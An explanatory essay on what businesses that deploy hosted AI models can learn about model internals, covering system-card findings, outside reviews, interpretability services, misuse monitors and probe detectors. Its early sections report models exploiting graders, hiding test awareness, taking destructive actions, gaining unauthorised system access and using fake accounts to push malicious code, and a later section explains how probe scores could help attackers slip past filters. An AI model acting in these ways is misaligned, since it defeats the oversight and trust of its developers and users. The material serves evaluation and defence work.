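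In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive as it takes them. If the analyses are right, the model does not take these actions out of ignorance, so a business that lets it delete files or send payments should probably restrict its permissions instead of relying on clearer instructions.

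The card also covers the model's awareness of being graded. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, in coding environments where the model had a high risk of gaming its grader, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden signs of this awareness. In 6% of episodes, the model was exploiting the grader. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example through extra hedging, but not the code itself. The 24% comes from training tasks with a high risk of gaming, so it doesn't measure how often the model tries to please a grader in customers' coding sessions.

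Anthropic has not always based its overall judgement on findings from inside the model. In the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models gained access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

### What a deployer can conclude

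Suppose the insurer reads that Opus 4.6 showed signs of test awareness in 16% of the transcripts from one coding test. This finding is about Anthropic's model, prompts and scoring method. The insurer may be using a newer model, such as Claude Opus 5, and it sends the model emails, not coding tasks. The insurer can't learn from this finding how often the model mislabels a complaint.

The same model can behave differently through the interface that customers use. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and then asked it for an odd number, it almost always gave an even one. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference, odd answers became much more common. This was some of their better evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses. But the original behaviour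 depended on small details of the prompt and the sampling settings, and it did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface, so a deployer that tried to confirm the finding there would probably have failed.

A deployer can use a published finding to judge which of the provider's other results to doubt. Suppose a provider reports that its model took destructive actions in 10 of 1,000 test runs, and that 160 of the runs showed signs of test awareness. If all ten destructive runs were among the other 840, the rate in those runs was about 1.2%, close to the reported 1%. But if the model held back in the 160 runs only because it recognized the test, it could take destructive actions in up to 170 of 1,000 similar real tasks. The true range might be wider still, because the measure of test awareness misses some cases. The deployer cannot correct the 1% figure, but it now knows that the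 figure is weaker evidence than it appeared, which it might never have learned from the test outputs alone.

This doubt has affected how outsiders judge Anthropic's models. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models and companies' assessments of their risks, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March. It disagreed with the report mainly because evaluation awareness might weaken the alignment assessment the report relied on. A similar dispute followed a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. This matters to deployers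 because only better training would carry over to real use.

A deployer can respond by making its own tests harder to recognize. To test its summaries, the lender could use copies of old loan files, with the same instructions and format as in daily work, instead of tidy invented ones. The low rate on real claude.ai conversations and the results of the realism edits both suggest this would help.

### What the public version leaves out

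Deployers read only what a provider has chosen to publish, but a few outside reviewers have seen more. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted *Risk Report* (2026) on its models as of mid-July. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic bases this claim on experience with earlier models, an analysis of the training process and its alignment assessment. It lists several limitations, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

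In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

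The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could therefore have agreed with METR about the overall risk but trusted the monitoring too much. The reason behind the conclusion also affects how long it holds. If a model is safe mainly because it is not yet capable enough to do serious harm, a deployer should not assume that the next version will also be safe.

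Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report, without separate access to the models or the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and those changes altered no conclusions.

In May, METR agreed with the conclusion of an Anthropic risk report on automated research but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. In November, METR reviewed the section on the same subject in Anthropic's August report (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It again agreed that the risk had been low, and this time added that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

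Redaction was heavier in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The reviewers disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. The study was about the speed of AI research, not interpretability, but Anthropic also decides what to publish about its models' internals and has the same reason to keep some of it secret.

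Anthropic also published some criticism of its own report. It had a Claude model review part of the document, and the review was largely favourable but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review also criticised Anthropic for fully redacting one of the most informative incidents when it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A model's review of its own developer is not independent evidence, but readers learned from this one that the report had left out relevant information.

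A report can also be incomplete because the provider has not found everything. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. It found a fourth in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organization. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had missed a set of transcripts in which models had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

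Publication is still useful despite these gaps. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming information when it had no obligation to do so. Such admissions are more credible than reassurance because they go against the company's interests. A deployer can reasonably give more weight to a provider's report that its model recognizes tests than to its report that it found no hidden objective.

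Few published findings are written in a way that would let anyone refute them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardized safety claims that others can cleanly verify, and that talk of auditing them is therefore premature. A deployer with some bargaining power could ask the provider to write each finding as a refutable claim that includes the number and type of transcripts and the scoring rule. It could also ask for the kind of statement that METR negotiated with Anthropic, in which a reviewer who has seen the full record discloses whether any of its conclusions depend on material that the public cannot see.

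## Buying interpretability as a service

Published findings describe a provider's own test transcripts, but an insurer mainly needs findings about its own emails. The insurer could send its text to someone who holds a model's weights and get back the result of an analysis. At least four services work roughly like this. Only one covers a frontier model, and it checks for misuse, so it would not detect a mislabelled complaint.

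| Service | What the customer receives | Models covered | Who can repeat the analysis | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ember, from Goodfire (December 2024) | Active SAE features, and controls for changing them | Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B | Anyone with the weights and the SAEs | None given at launch |
| National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) | Results of the user's own experiments, including activations | Models with open weights | Anyone with the weights and enough hardware | Free to researchers |
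| Clarity, from Guide Labs (June 2026) | Concepts and similar training texts for each part of an answer | Steerling-8B | Anyone with the weights | None given; by invitation |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, from Anthropic (September 2026) | Flags for suspected misuse | Anthropic's most capable models | Only Anthropic, although customers can check each flag | Free, apart from cloud storage |

### Feature readings from open models

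Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, launched Ember as a hosted interface to two of Meta's open models. A customer sent in some text, Goodfire's servers ran a Llama model on it, and an SAE turned the model's activations into features. The customer could see which features were active, turn one up or down, and compare the model's new answer with the old one.

As an example of what a customer could build with these readings, Goodfire trained a decision tree to judge the sentiment of financial texts. A decision tree applies a short series of tests, such as whether a feature's activity exceeds 0.4. Goodfire's tree used three features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion". It reached only 75% accuracy, though with little tuning. A compliance officer could follow every step from the features to the result, which is much harder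 with a probe that adds up thousands of unnamed numbers, but would still have to trust the labels.

Ember's readings were unusually easy to check because Llama's weights are public and Goodfire later released the SAEs, as promised. An independent reviewer could run the same email through the same model and confirm the readings, so they pass the part of Seth and Sankarapu's test that requires evidence an outsider can reproduce.

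However, Ember's readings are about Llama. If GPT-6.2 Astra labels an email as a complaint and the insurer then sends that email to Ember, the insurer learns how Llama responds to the email, not why Astra chose the label. To get evidence about its own classifier, the insurer would have to label its emails with Llama too, and both of these Llama models date from 2024.

The insurer may no longer be able to buy Ember in this form. In April 2025, Goodfire added a note that Ember had grown into a general platform for many kinds of model. By September 2026, the product menu on its website, seen on the page for *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), listed a different product, Silico. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes Silico as an agent that plans and runs interpretability experiments on a team's own models and data.

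Goodfire now aims its language-model work, and the results it advertises, at companies that train or fine-tune models. In one result, Goodfire trained Google's open model Gemma 3 12B using probes to provide the reward signal. It reports 58% fewer hallucinations, at about one-ninetieth of the cost of having a language model judge the answers. An insurer that rents a finished model cannot use this method, but one that fine-tunes an open model could. Rakuten, one of Ember's first partners, later worked with Goodfire to run a detector for personal data in production.

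### Experiments on hosted models

NDIF gives its users more freedom than Ember did. It is a research facility based at Northeastern University in Boston, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Users write their experiments with nnsight, a free Python library.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a Llama model relies on a "repeated charge" direction when it labels an email. Her program reads the activation at layer 20, removes that direction, lets the model continue, and saves the new probability of "complaint". The library turns these instructions into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF. NDIF's servers carry out the operations while the model runs and return only the values she saved. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, she has evidence that the model uses the direction, which a feature reading alone could not provide.

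NDIF lets several researchers share one loaded copy of a model, so none of them needs the hardware to run it. This gives them much of what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, but only to models whose weights are already public. NDIF is a research service, so an insurer should not send it customers' emails or build a daily process on it without first agreeing terms. It would be more useful earlier, for testing on invented emails whether a probe for health data works at all.

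A frontier provider could accept experiments in the same form while keeping its weights on its own servers. But it would have to restrict what users save, because a large collection of activations reveals a lot about a model.

### A model built to report its concepts

The start-up Guide Labs thinks analysing finished models is the wrong approach. Its chief executive, Adebayo (2024), argues in *Interpretable Intelligence* that reverse engineering has produced plausible-looking explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer and understand. The company therefore built interpretability into a language model, Steerling-8B, during training. Respan's product comparison, *guide labs vs voyage ai*, describes it as an open-source model with a layer of concepts inserted into the transformer.

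In the simplest design of this kind, the model's score for a possible next token is a sum:

score = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ + r

Here cᵢ is the strength of concept i, vᵢ is how much that concept promotes the token, and r is everything that bypasses the concepts. Suppose the token is "lion". A wildlife concept contributes 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0, a travel concept contributes 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2, and r is 0.3. The concepts account for 3.2 of the total score of 3.5. If r were 3.0, the user would see the same sensible list of concepts, but it would account for only about half of the score. A buyer should therefore ask how large r usually is and whether the wildlife concept really tracks wildlife.

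Guide Labs offers Steerling-8B through Clarity, a chat service. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) shows the model answering a question about African fauna. The user can click on a chunk of the answer to see the concepts the model used to generate it and the chunks of training data most similar to it. The user can also amplify or suppress a concept. In one demonstration, amplifying "Marine Sea Life" turned the answer towards fish.

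Plant and Guo present the training texts as a way to trace an answer to its source, but the panel ranks texts by similarity, and a similar text may not have caused the answer. If the training data contained a thousand near-copies of a passage about lions, removing the top match would probably not change the answer.

Plant and Guo claim too much for another demonstration. When asked to describe a computer scientist, the model wrote about a man. After they suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", its description was gender neutral. They conclude that one can be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring, but a model can write neutral descriptions and still rank women's applications lower. An employer would need to test for that with paired applications, as the lender did with loan files.

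Clarity is the only one of the four services that returns concept readings and similar training texts with each answer by design. Someone who runs Steerling-8B independently can also check the concept readings. The trade-off is a much smaller model. According to Respan, Steerling-8B reaches 90% of the capability of a standard model, which is not the same as 90% of a frontier model's. It might be good enough to sort emails into three categories, and the insurer could test this on a few hundred labelled examples. Summarising loan files would be harder for it.

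### Anthropic's monitors

Frontier providers also analyse customers' traffic for their own purposes, mostly to catch people misusing the model. Anthropic has published the most detail about how it does this.

One of its monitors, self-assessment, prompts Claude rather than reading its activations. After each response, software appends a short instruction asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, and whether it refused, and gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the servers have already processed the conversation and stored the intermediate results. A separate classifier would have to process a 20,000-token conversation from the start, while self-assessment adds only the instruction and a few output tokens.

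Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. At a 1% false-positive rate, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another automated classifier, so they exclude any harm that both missed. Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms when harm is rare. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, self-assessment at these rates would flag 780 of them along with about 9,990 harmless ones, so about 7% of its flags would be correct. The priority score helps Anthropic decide which flagged conversations to read first.

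Self-assessment is still useful to Anthropic. Since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. But its one-sentence explanations are generated text, like the model's account of why it chose "complaint".

Anthropic wants monitors that read activations directly. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models may increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which would leave less for a text-based monitor to catch. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

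Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text. His team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A deployer cannot investigate a doubtful reading, so it should be at least as cautious.

### Flags for the customer

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is the closest Anthropic has come to sharing the results of its monitoring with customers. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days, because an attack spread across many sessions and accounts can be invisible in any one of them. Many regulated businesses found this hard to accept for privacy reasons, and EFS arose from that dispute. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's offer to monitor data that stays in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption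 keys.

Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including members of a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight of the group's members spent months working on who should hold the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a human may look.

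Anthropic's systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber weapons or signs of stolen credentials. They send flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the cloud company bills for storage and data transfers. Access is limited, and the sign-up page, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that completing the form does not guarantee it. Anthropic planned to make EFS broadly available in the autumn.

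A bank can check how many of the monitor's flags are correct. If it receives 40 flags in three months and its staff confirm misuse in ten, 25% were correct. Finding out what the monitor missed is harder, although the bank holds the stored traffic and could review a random sample. If it finds no misuse in 2,000 unflagged sessions, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate among unflagged sessions is below about 0.15%. In a million sessions, that allows up to 1,500 missed cases, so the monitor's recall could be anywhere from under 1% to 100%.

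The bank could reasonably show its supervisor that it has this control and that its staff follow up on the flags. It could not use the flags to support the lender's claim about unsupported figures in loan summaries, because EFS does not look for such figures.

### What frontier providers return

In its announcement of EFS, Anthropic promises customers only a flag and doesn't mention probes or activations. OpenAI's developer reference page lists no probe scores or feature readings among the data a caller can request. Google has trained probes on Gemini's activations to detect misuse, but uses them for its own safeguards.

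Customers get somewhat more than a blocked response. Google's 2025 documentation described ratings that accompany a Gemini reply and estimate how likely the text is to be harassment, hate speech, sexual content or dangerous content. Customers could read these ratings and choose the level at which to block, but could not request a rating of another property, such as whether an email contains health data. Anthropic's documentation from the same year described only a stop reason, "refusal", at the end of any response its classifiers stopped.

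Suppose a policyholder emails the insurer a detailed account of how a burglar disabled an alarm, and the provider blocks the response. The insurer can see the block and send the email to an employee. But it cannot tell whether a probe, a text classifier or the model's training caused the refusal, so it cannot predict which similar emails will be blocked.

As far as their documentation shows, none of the three companies sells per-request probe scores or feature readings from its frontier models. They share methods more freely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, released their training code and trained NLAs for popular open models. Another company could use these to offer written descriptions as a service for those open models, but not for Claude.

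### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire would be one of four organisations studying OpenAI's models from inside the company. The others are Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which also study the safety of AI models.

Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor training runs, debug them and improve alignment. In September, Goodfire reported probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its developers intended.

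The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers rather than for deployers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that these researchers are the primary audience and will use the findings to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some findings as the work proceeds. Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help with interpretability.

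His description fits better than "independent assessment". Apollo's part of the programme, by contrast, starts from four stated claims, including that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential evidence but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. A deployer could cite such a report to support a particular claim. Goodfire's published findings may be more interesting scientifically but may not support any claim a deployer needs to make.

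Goodfire also has commercial ties to the companies it might examine. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, and describes the startup as backed by Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly declined. OpenAI's rules for the programme include disclosure of conflicts of interest, which matters more if Goodfire's findings are used to reassure outsiders.

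The programme gives all four organisations less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

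### Why providers hold internals back

Providers have several reasons for keeping internals from customers, and the reasons apply with very different force to different kinds of finding.

Model owners worry that explanations help competitors copy a model. For example, suppose a model computes f(x) = w·x + b from 1,000 input numbers. Someone who sees only outputs needs 1,001 well-chosen queries to work out the 1,000 entries of w and the constant b. If each answer comes with a gradient, one query is enough, because the gradient of f is w, and subtracting w·x from the output gives b. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli et al., 2019) extends this to networks with one hidden layer, with a method whose number of gradient queries does not grow with the size of the input.

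Nobody can copy a whole frontier model this way, but researchers have recovered part of a production model with much less access. A language model computes its scores for all possible next tokens by multiplying its last activation by a large matrix. If the activation has 2,000 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every list of 100,000 scores is a combination of the matrix's 2,000 columns. Anyone who collects more than 2,000 such lists can therefore work out the size of the activation and recover the matrix up to a change of coordinates. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this in 2024 to two small OpenAI models for under $20, using token probabilities and a setting that let callers raise or lower a token's score. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces.

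Sharing activations would give away far more than sharing output tokens. One token chosen from 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. An activation with 5,000 entries of 16 bits each carries up to 80,000 bits, and a competitor could train its own model to reproduce it. A probe score rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits. A competitor that collected a million scores could train a copy of the detector, but it would learn little about the model. The risk of copying is therefore only a weak reason to withhold a single score, though it is a good reason to withhold activations.

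Scores carry a different risk because attackers could use them to evade a safeguard. Suppose a provider blocks any request that scores above 0.5 on a probe for cyberattacks. An attacker who sees only that a request was blocked has to guess which changes in wording help. Seeing the score fall from 0.93 to 0.81 to 0.62 makes it much easier to get below 0.5. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives both concerns, revealing proprietary information and helping threat actors, as reasons for its redactions. Helping attackers is hardly a concern with a probe that detects health data in an insurer's emails, because the customers who write them never see the score and have no reason to lower it.

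Running a probe adds very little computation. A model with 8 billion weights does about 16 billion operations per token, and a probe on an activation of 4,096 entries adds about 8,000. The encoder of an SAE with 65,536 units would add about 540 million, or roughly 3%. Producing written descriptions with an NLA takes far more computation.

The larger expense for a probe is people's time. Someone has to define the property, label examples, choose a threshold and answer customers who think a score is wrong. Much of this work has to be repeated for each new model, because the same direction in its activations may represent something else. A provider that sold scores would also be making a claim about their accuracy, and a customer who relied on a wrong score might hold the provider responsible. Designing the service takes effort too. Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies to design one that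 returns only flags.

### Explanations that reveal less

A provider may be able to explain a decision truthfully without exposing the whole model. Chudi Zhong, Panyu Chen and Cynthia Rudin proposed a way to do this in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025). They call a model "interpretable" if people can understand and justify each prediction, and "transparent" if outsiders can easily reconstruct its rules.

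Their method, FaithfulDefense, is for models made of logical rules. Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan if either of these is true:

- the applicant missed two payments in the past year
- the applicant's debts exceed 60% of income and the applicant has been in the job for less than a year

If an applicant meets both conditions, the lender can truthfully give either as the explanation. If the lender has already told other applicants about missed payments, repeating that reason reveals nothing new, but giving the second condition would reveal another rule. FaithfulDefense chooses among the true explanations to reveal as little as possible about the rest of the model over many requests.

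This does not remove the conflict entirely, because any true rule reveals the model's decision for everyone who meets it. The method could also work against the applicant's interests, since a person who hears only about the missed payments may fix those and be refused again because of the debts. US lenders could also breach Regulation B if they left out a principal reason.

The idea is also much harder to apply to a language model. When a model is a set of rules, anyone who has it can confirm that an explanation is completely faithful, but a language model has no such list of rules to choose from.

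A provider could still adopt the division between what it explains and what it exposes, giving the lender only the score from the probe for unsupported figures and keeping the activations and the probe's weights to itself. The risk of copying would be small, and the lender's underwriters have no motive to evade the probe. The main remaining obstacle is the provider's cost, which the lender could offer to pay. The contract would need to require the provider to give notice before changing the model version or the threshold, so that the lender can retest the probe.

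## Running the analysis oneself

A lender whose provider will not supply a probe score can still gather evidence about how the hosted model behaves by changing the text it sends and recording how the answer changes. It can also run a smaller model with public weights on the same text and read the smaller model's activations, which gives evidence about the text.

### Deleting a passage and asking again

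Suppose the lender also asks its hosted model to suggest "approve" or "decline" for each loan file, as advice to the underwriter. On one file the probability of "decline" is 0.80. It falls to 0.50 when the lender removes the paragraph about the applicant's credit card debts. The paragraph's score is the difference, 0.30.

If the interface returns log-probabilities, the lender can get each number from a single query. This works less well with a model that reasons before it answers, because the label's log-probability then depends on the reasoning the model wrote on that run. For such a model, the lender should run each version many times and count the answers. If the model declined in 80 of 100 runs of one version and 50 of 100 runs of the other, the score would be 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.43.

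Deleting one passage at a time can miss the main reason for an answer, for example if the bank statement and credit report in another file record the same two missed payments.

| Version of the file | Probability of "decline" | Fall from the full file |
|---|---|---|
| Full file | 0.80 | – |
| Without the entry in the bank statement | 0.80 | 0 |
| Without the entry in the credit report | 0.80 | 0 |
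| Without either entry | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Each entry scores zero when deleted alone, because the model can still get the information about missed payments from the other. A lender that stopped after the single deletions would conclude that the missed payments made no difference, and might leave them out of the notice to the applicant. Deleting both entries shows that the missed payments made a large difference.

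Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, deal with this by averaging over every order of removal. If the lender removes the bank entry first, that entry gets 0 and the credit report gets 0.45. In the opposite order the scores are reversed, so each entry averages 0.225. But a file with 20 passages has 2^20, or about a million, possible versions, which is too many to query, so practical methods only sample them. Testing every pair of passages takes 190 versions, or 9,500 queries at 50 runs each. A lender that knows its files can do better by deleting facts instead of passages, for example by finding every mention of the missed payments and removing them together.

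The model may also suggest "decline" because a deletion has left the file incomplete, for example by removing the only proof of income. The lender can avoid this by replacing the passage with an unremarkable one of the same type, such as a payslip showing a typical salary.

Methods such as LIME go further and fit a simple formula to the model's answers on many altered inputs. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) traces the errors of such methods to the choice of altered inputs, which may be too few or too different from the original, and to the formula, which may be too simple to match the model's behavior. A customer who can't see the model's parameters can't check the explanation, so if it looks strange, they can't tell whether the model or the method is at fault.

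Cong and colleagues found an exact solution for one family of models. A piecewise linear classifier divides its inputs into regions and applies one linear rule in each. Within a region, the probabilities y₁ and y₂ of two classes satisfy

ln(y₁/y₂) = D·x + B

where x is the list of input numbers, D holds the weight of each one and B is a constant. With two input numbers there are three unknowns, so three queries are enough to solve for them, and a fourth shows whether all the queries fell in the same region. This does not carry over to a hosted language model. The lender cannot change a word by a tiny amount, and attention multiplies activations together, so the model is not piecewise linear.

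A plain deletion score needs no fitted formula. It measures only how much a given change to a given file shifted the answer, but anyone with access to the same model version can repeat the test.

### Rakuten's detector for personal data

A sidecar model is a second, smaller model with open weights that a business runs beside its main one to read the smaller model's activations. The best-documented case is at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company with more than 44 million monthly users in Japan. Goodfire's customer story, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, explains that Rakuten wanted to keep customers' personal data from its model providers. It therefore had to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to its AI agents before passing the messages on.

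According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), the detector had to be cheap enough to run on every message and miss very little. Rakuten did not want to train it on real customers' data, so the team used messages generated by a language model. Goodfire's researchers had no access to the production data, so they could not know in advance how much it would differ from the generated messages.

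The sidecar was Llama 3.1 8B. For each message, the system worked as follows:

1. The software cut the message into chunks of at most 128 tokens and ran the sidecar on each.
2. It recorded the activation at every token after layer 12, a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. An SAE with 32,768 features, eight for each of those numbers, turned each activation into a short list of active features.
4. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, labelled each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

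The team measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The SAE probe found the personal data with an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when the team prompted the same Llama model to find it. Goodfire concludes that a model's activations can hold a lot of information that is hard to get out by prompting.

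That conclusion is reasonable, but the probe both read activations and learned from labelled examples, whereas the prompted model had only instructions. Some of the gap could come from the examples. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) reports a result similar to Goodfire's in a different setting. Linear probes on a model's internal states identified unsafe behaviour by AI agents more reliably than the outputs of guard models, which developers train to judge safety.

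An F1 score also doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes more often. A detector with 96% precision and 96% recall has an F1 of 96%, but so does one with 93% precision and 99% recall. Rakuten would much prefer the second, because missing an address is worse for it than deleting something needlessly.

The probe was also cheaper to run than larger models prompted as judges. Those models could match its accuracy, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much. Goodfire's customer story gives the lower multiple as 15 instead of 10. Both judges date from 2025, so a business deciding today should repeat the comparison with current models and prices.

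Rakuten deployed the SAE probe, in what Goodfire calls the first known enterprise use of SAEs for guardrails on a language model, although the probe was not clearly the most accurate detector in the study. The team had also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, on the same task. DeBERTa matched the probe's recall when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and had higher recall when covering half of an item was enough.

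Goodfire says some businesses should fine-tune a small model instead of using probes, but argues that probes make it easier to add detectors later. If Rakuten next wants to detect bank details, it can add another probe to the sidecar at almost no running cost, without changing the existing detector's accuracy. With DeBERTa, it would have to either retrain the model, and risk making it worse at the old task, or run a second model. A business should probably start with a fine-tuned classifier if it has one property to detect, but the case for a sidecar is stronger if it has a dozen.

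Goodfire also argues that a reader can inspect the SAE's features to check that the probe responds to personal data and not to a spurious pattern in the training data. It describes the features its probe used as very interpretable but published no results on this.

### Sparse autoencoders and simpler probes

The usual alternative to an SAE probe is a probe on the activations themselves. At Rakuten, the SAE probe performed better, especially when the team moved from synthetic messages to real ones. This surprised Goodfire's researchers, because most earlier work had found the opposite.

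Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the broadest comparison. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and fitted probes to the activations of Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary methods, then measured it on separate test data. They repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the candidates. If SAEs give a practical advantage, the second procedure should do better on the test data.

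The procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average accuracy on the test data fell slightly. The researchers then tried conditions in which they expected SAEs to help: few training examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts. SAEs gave no consistent advantage in any of them.

A feature with a sensible label can still be misleading. One feature, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. When the researchers translated the texts into French, it scored 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. An insurer with customers in two languages could deploy such a detector, relying on its label, and miss most of the cases in one of them.

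Kantamneni and colleagues also show that a weak baseline can make SAEs look better than they are. Their SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks when the SAE probes could use every token in a text and the ordinary probes could use only the last one. When both could use every token, that fell to 8.7%.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a task closer to a deployer's needs, detecting requests with harmful intent. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes for this task and tested them on data sets and jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) that were not used in training. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect on the new data. Probes built on a few SAE features did worse on it, even when they had matched the linear probes on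 familiar data. The team had expected the SAE probes to handle unfamiliar data better, since using only a few features would give them less chance to learn accidental patterns.

The SAEs did help the team notice that its harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket, so a probe could have learned to detect brackets instead of harm. The team thinks it could have found this without SAEs, given more time. It moved most of its effort to other methods, citing these results, similar ones from other groups and known defects of SAEs.

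In a discussion of the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argues that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that work better on new data, so such experiments are weak evidence about whether SAEs describe a model well. He adds that using a linear probe only as a classifier, without studying the direction it found, is not really interpretability. Both points seem right, but the negative results still matter to a deployer that needs an accurate classifier, for example to detect health data in emails.

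Goodfire offers several reasons why Rakuten's case differed. The gap between invented and real messages may have been larger than in earlier tests. The SAE was smaller relative to the model than most. The probes labeled single tokens instead of whole texts. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. The study has some evidence for this last reason, since ordinary activation probes did better than SAE probes on English-only data.

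A business working in English should therefore start by comparing a linear probe with a small fine-tuned classifier. It can then add an SAE probe to the comparison, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, and keep that probe only if it does better on the business's own data.

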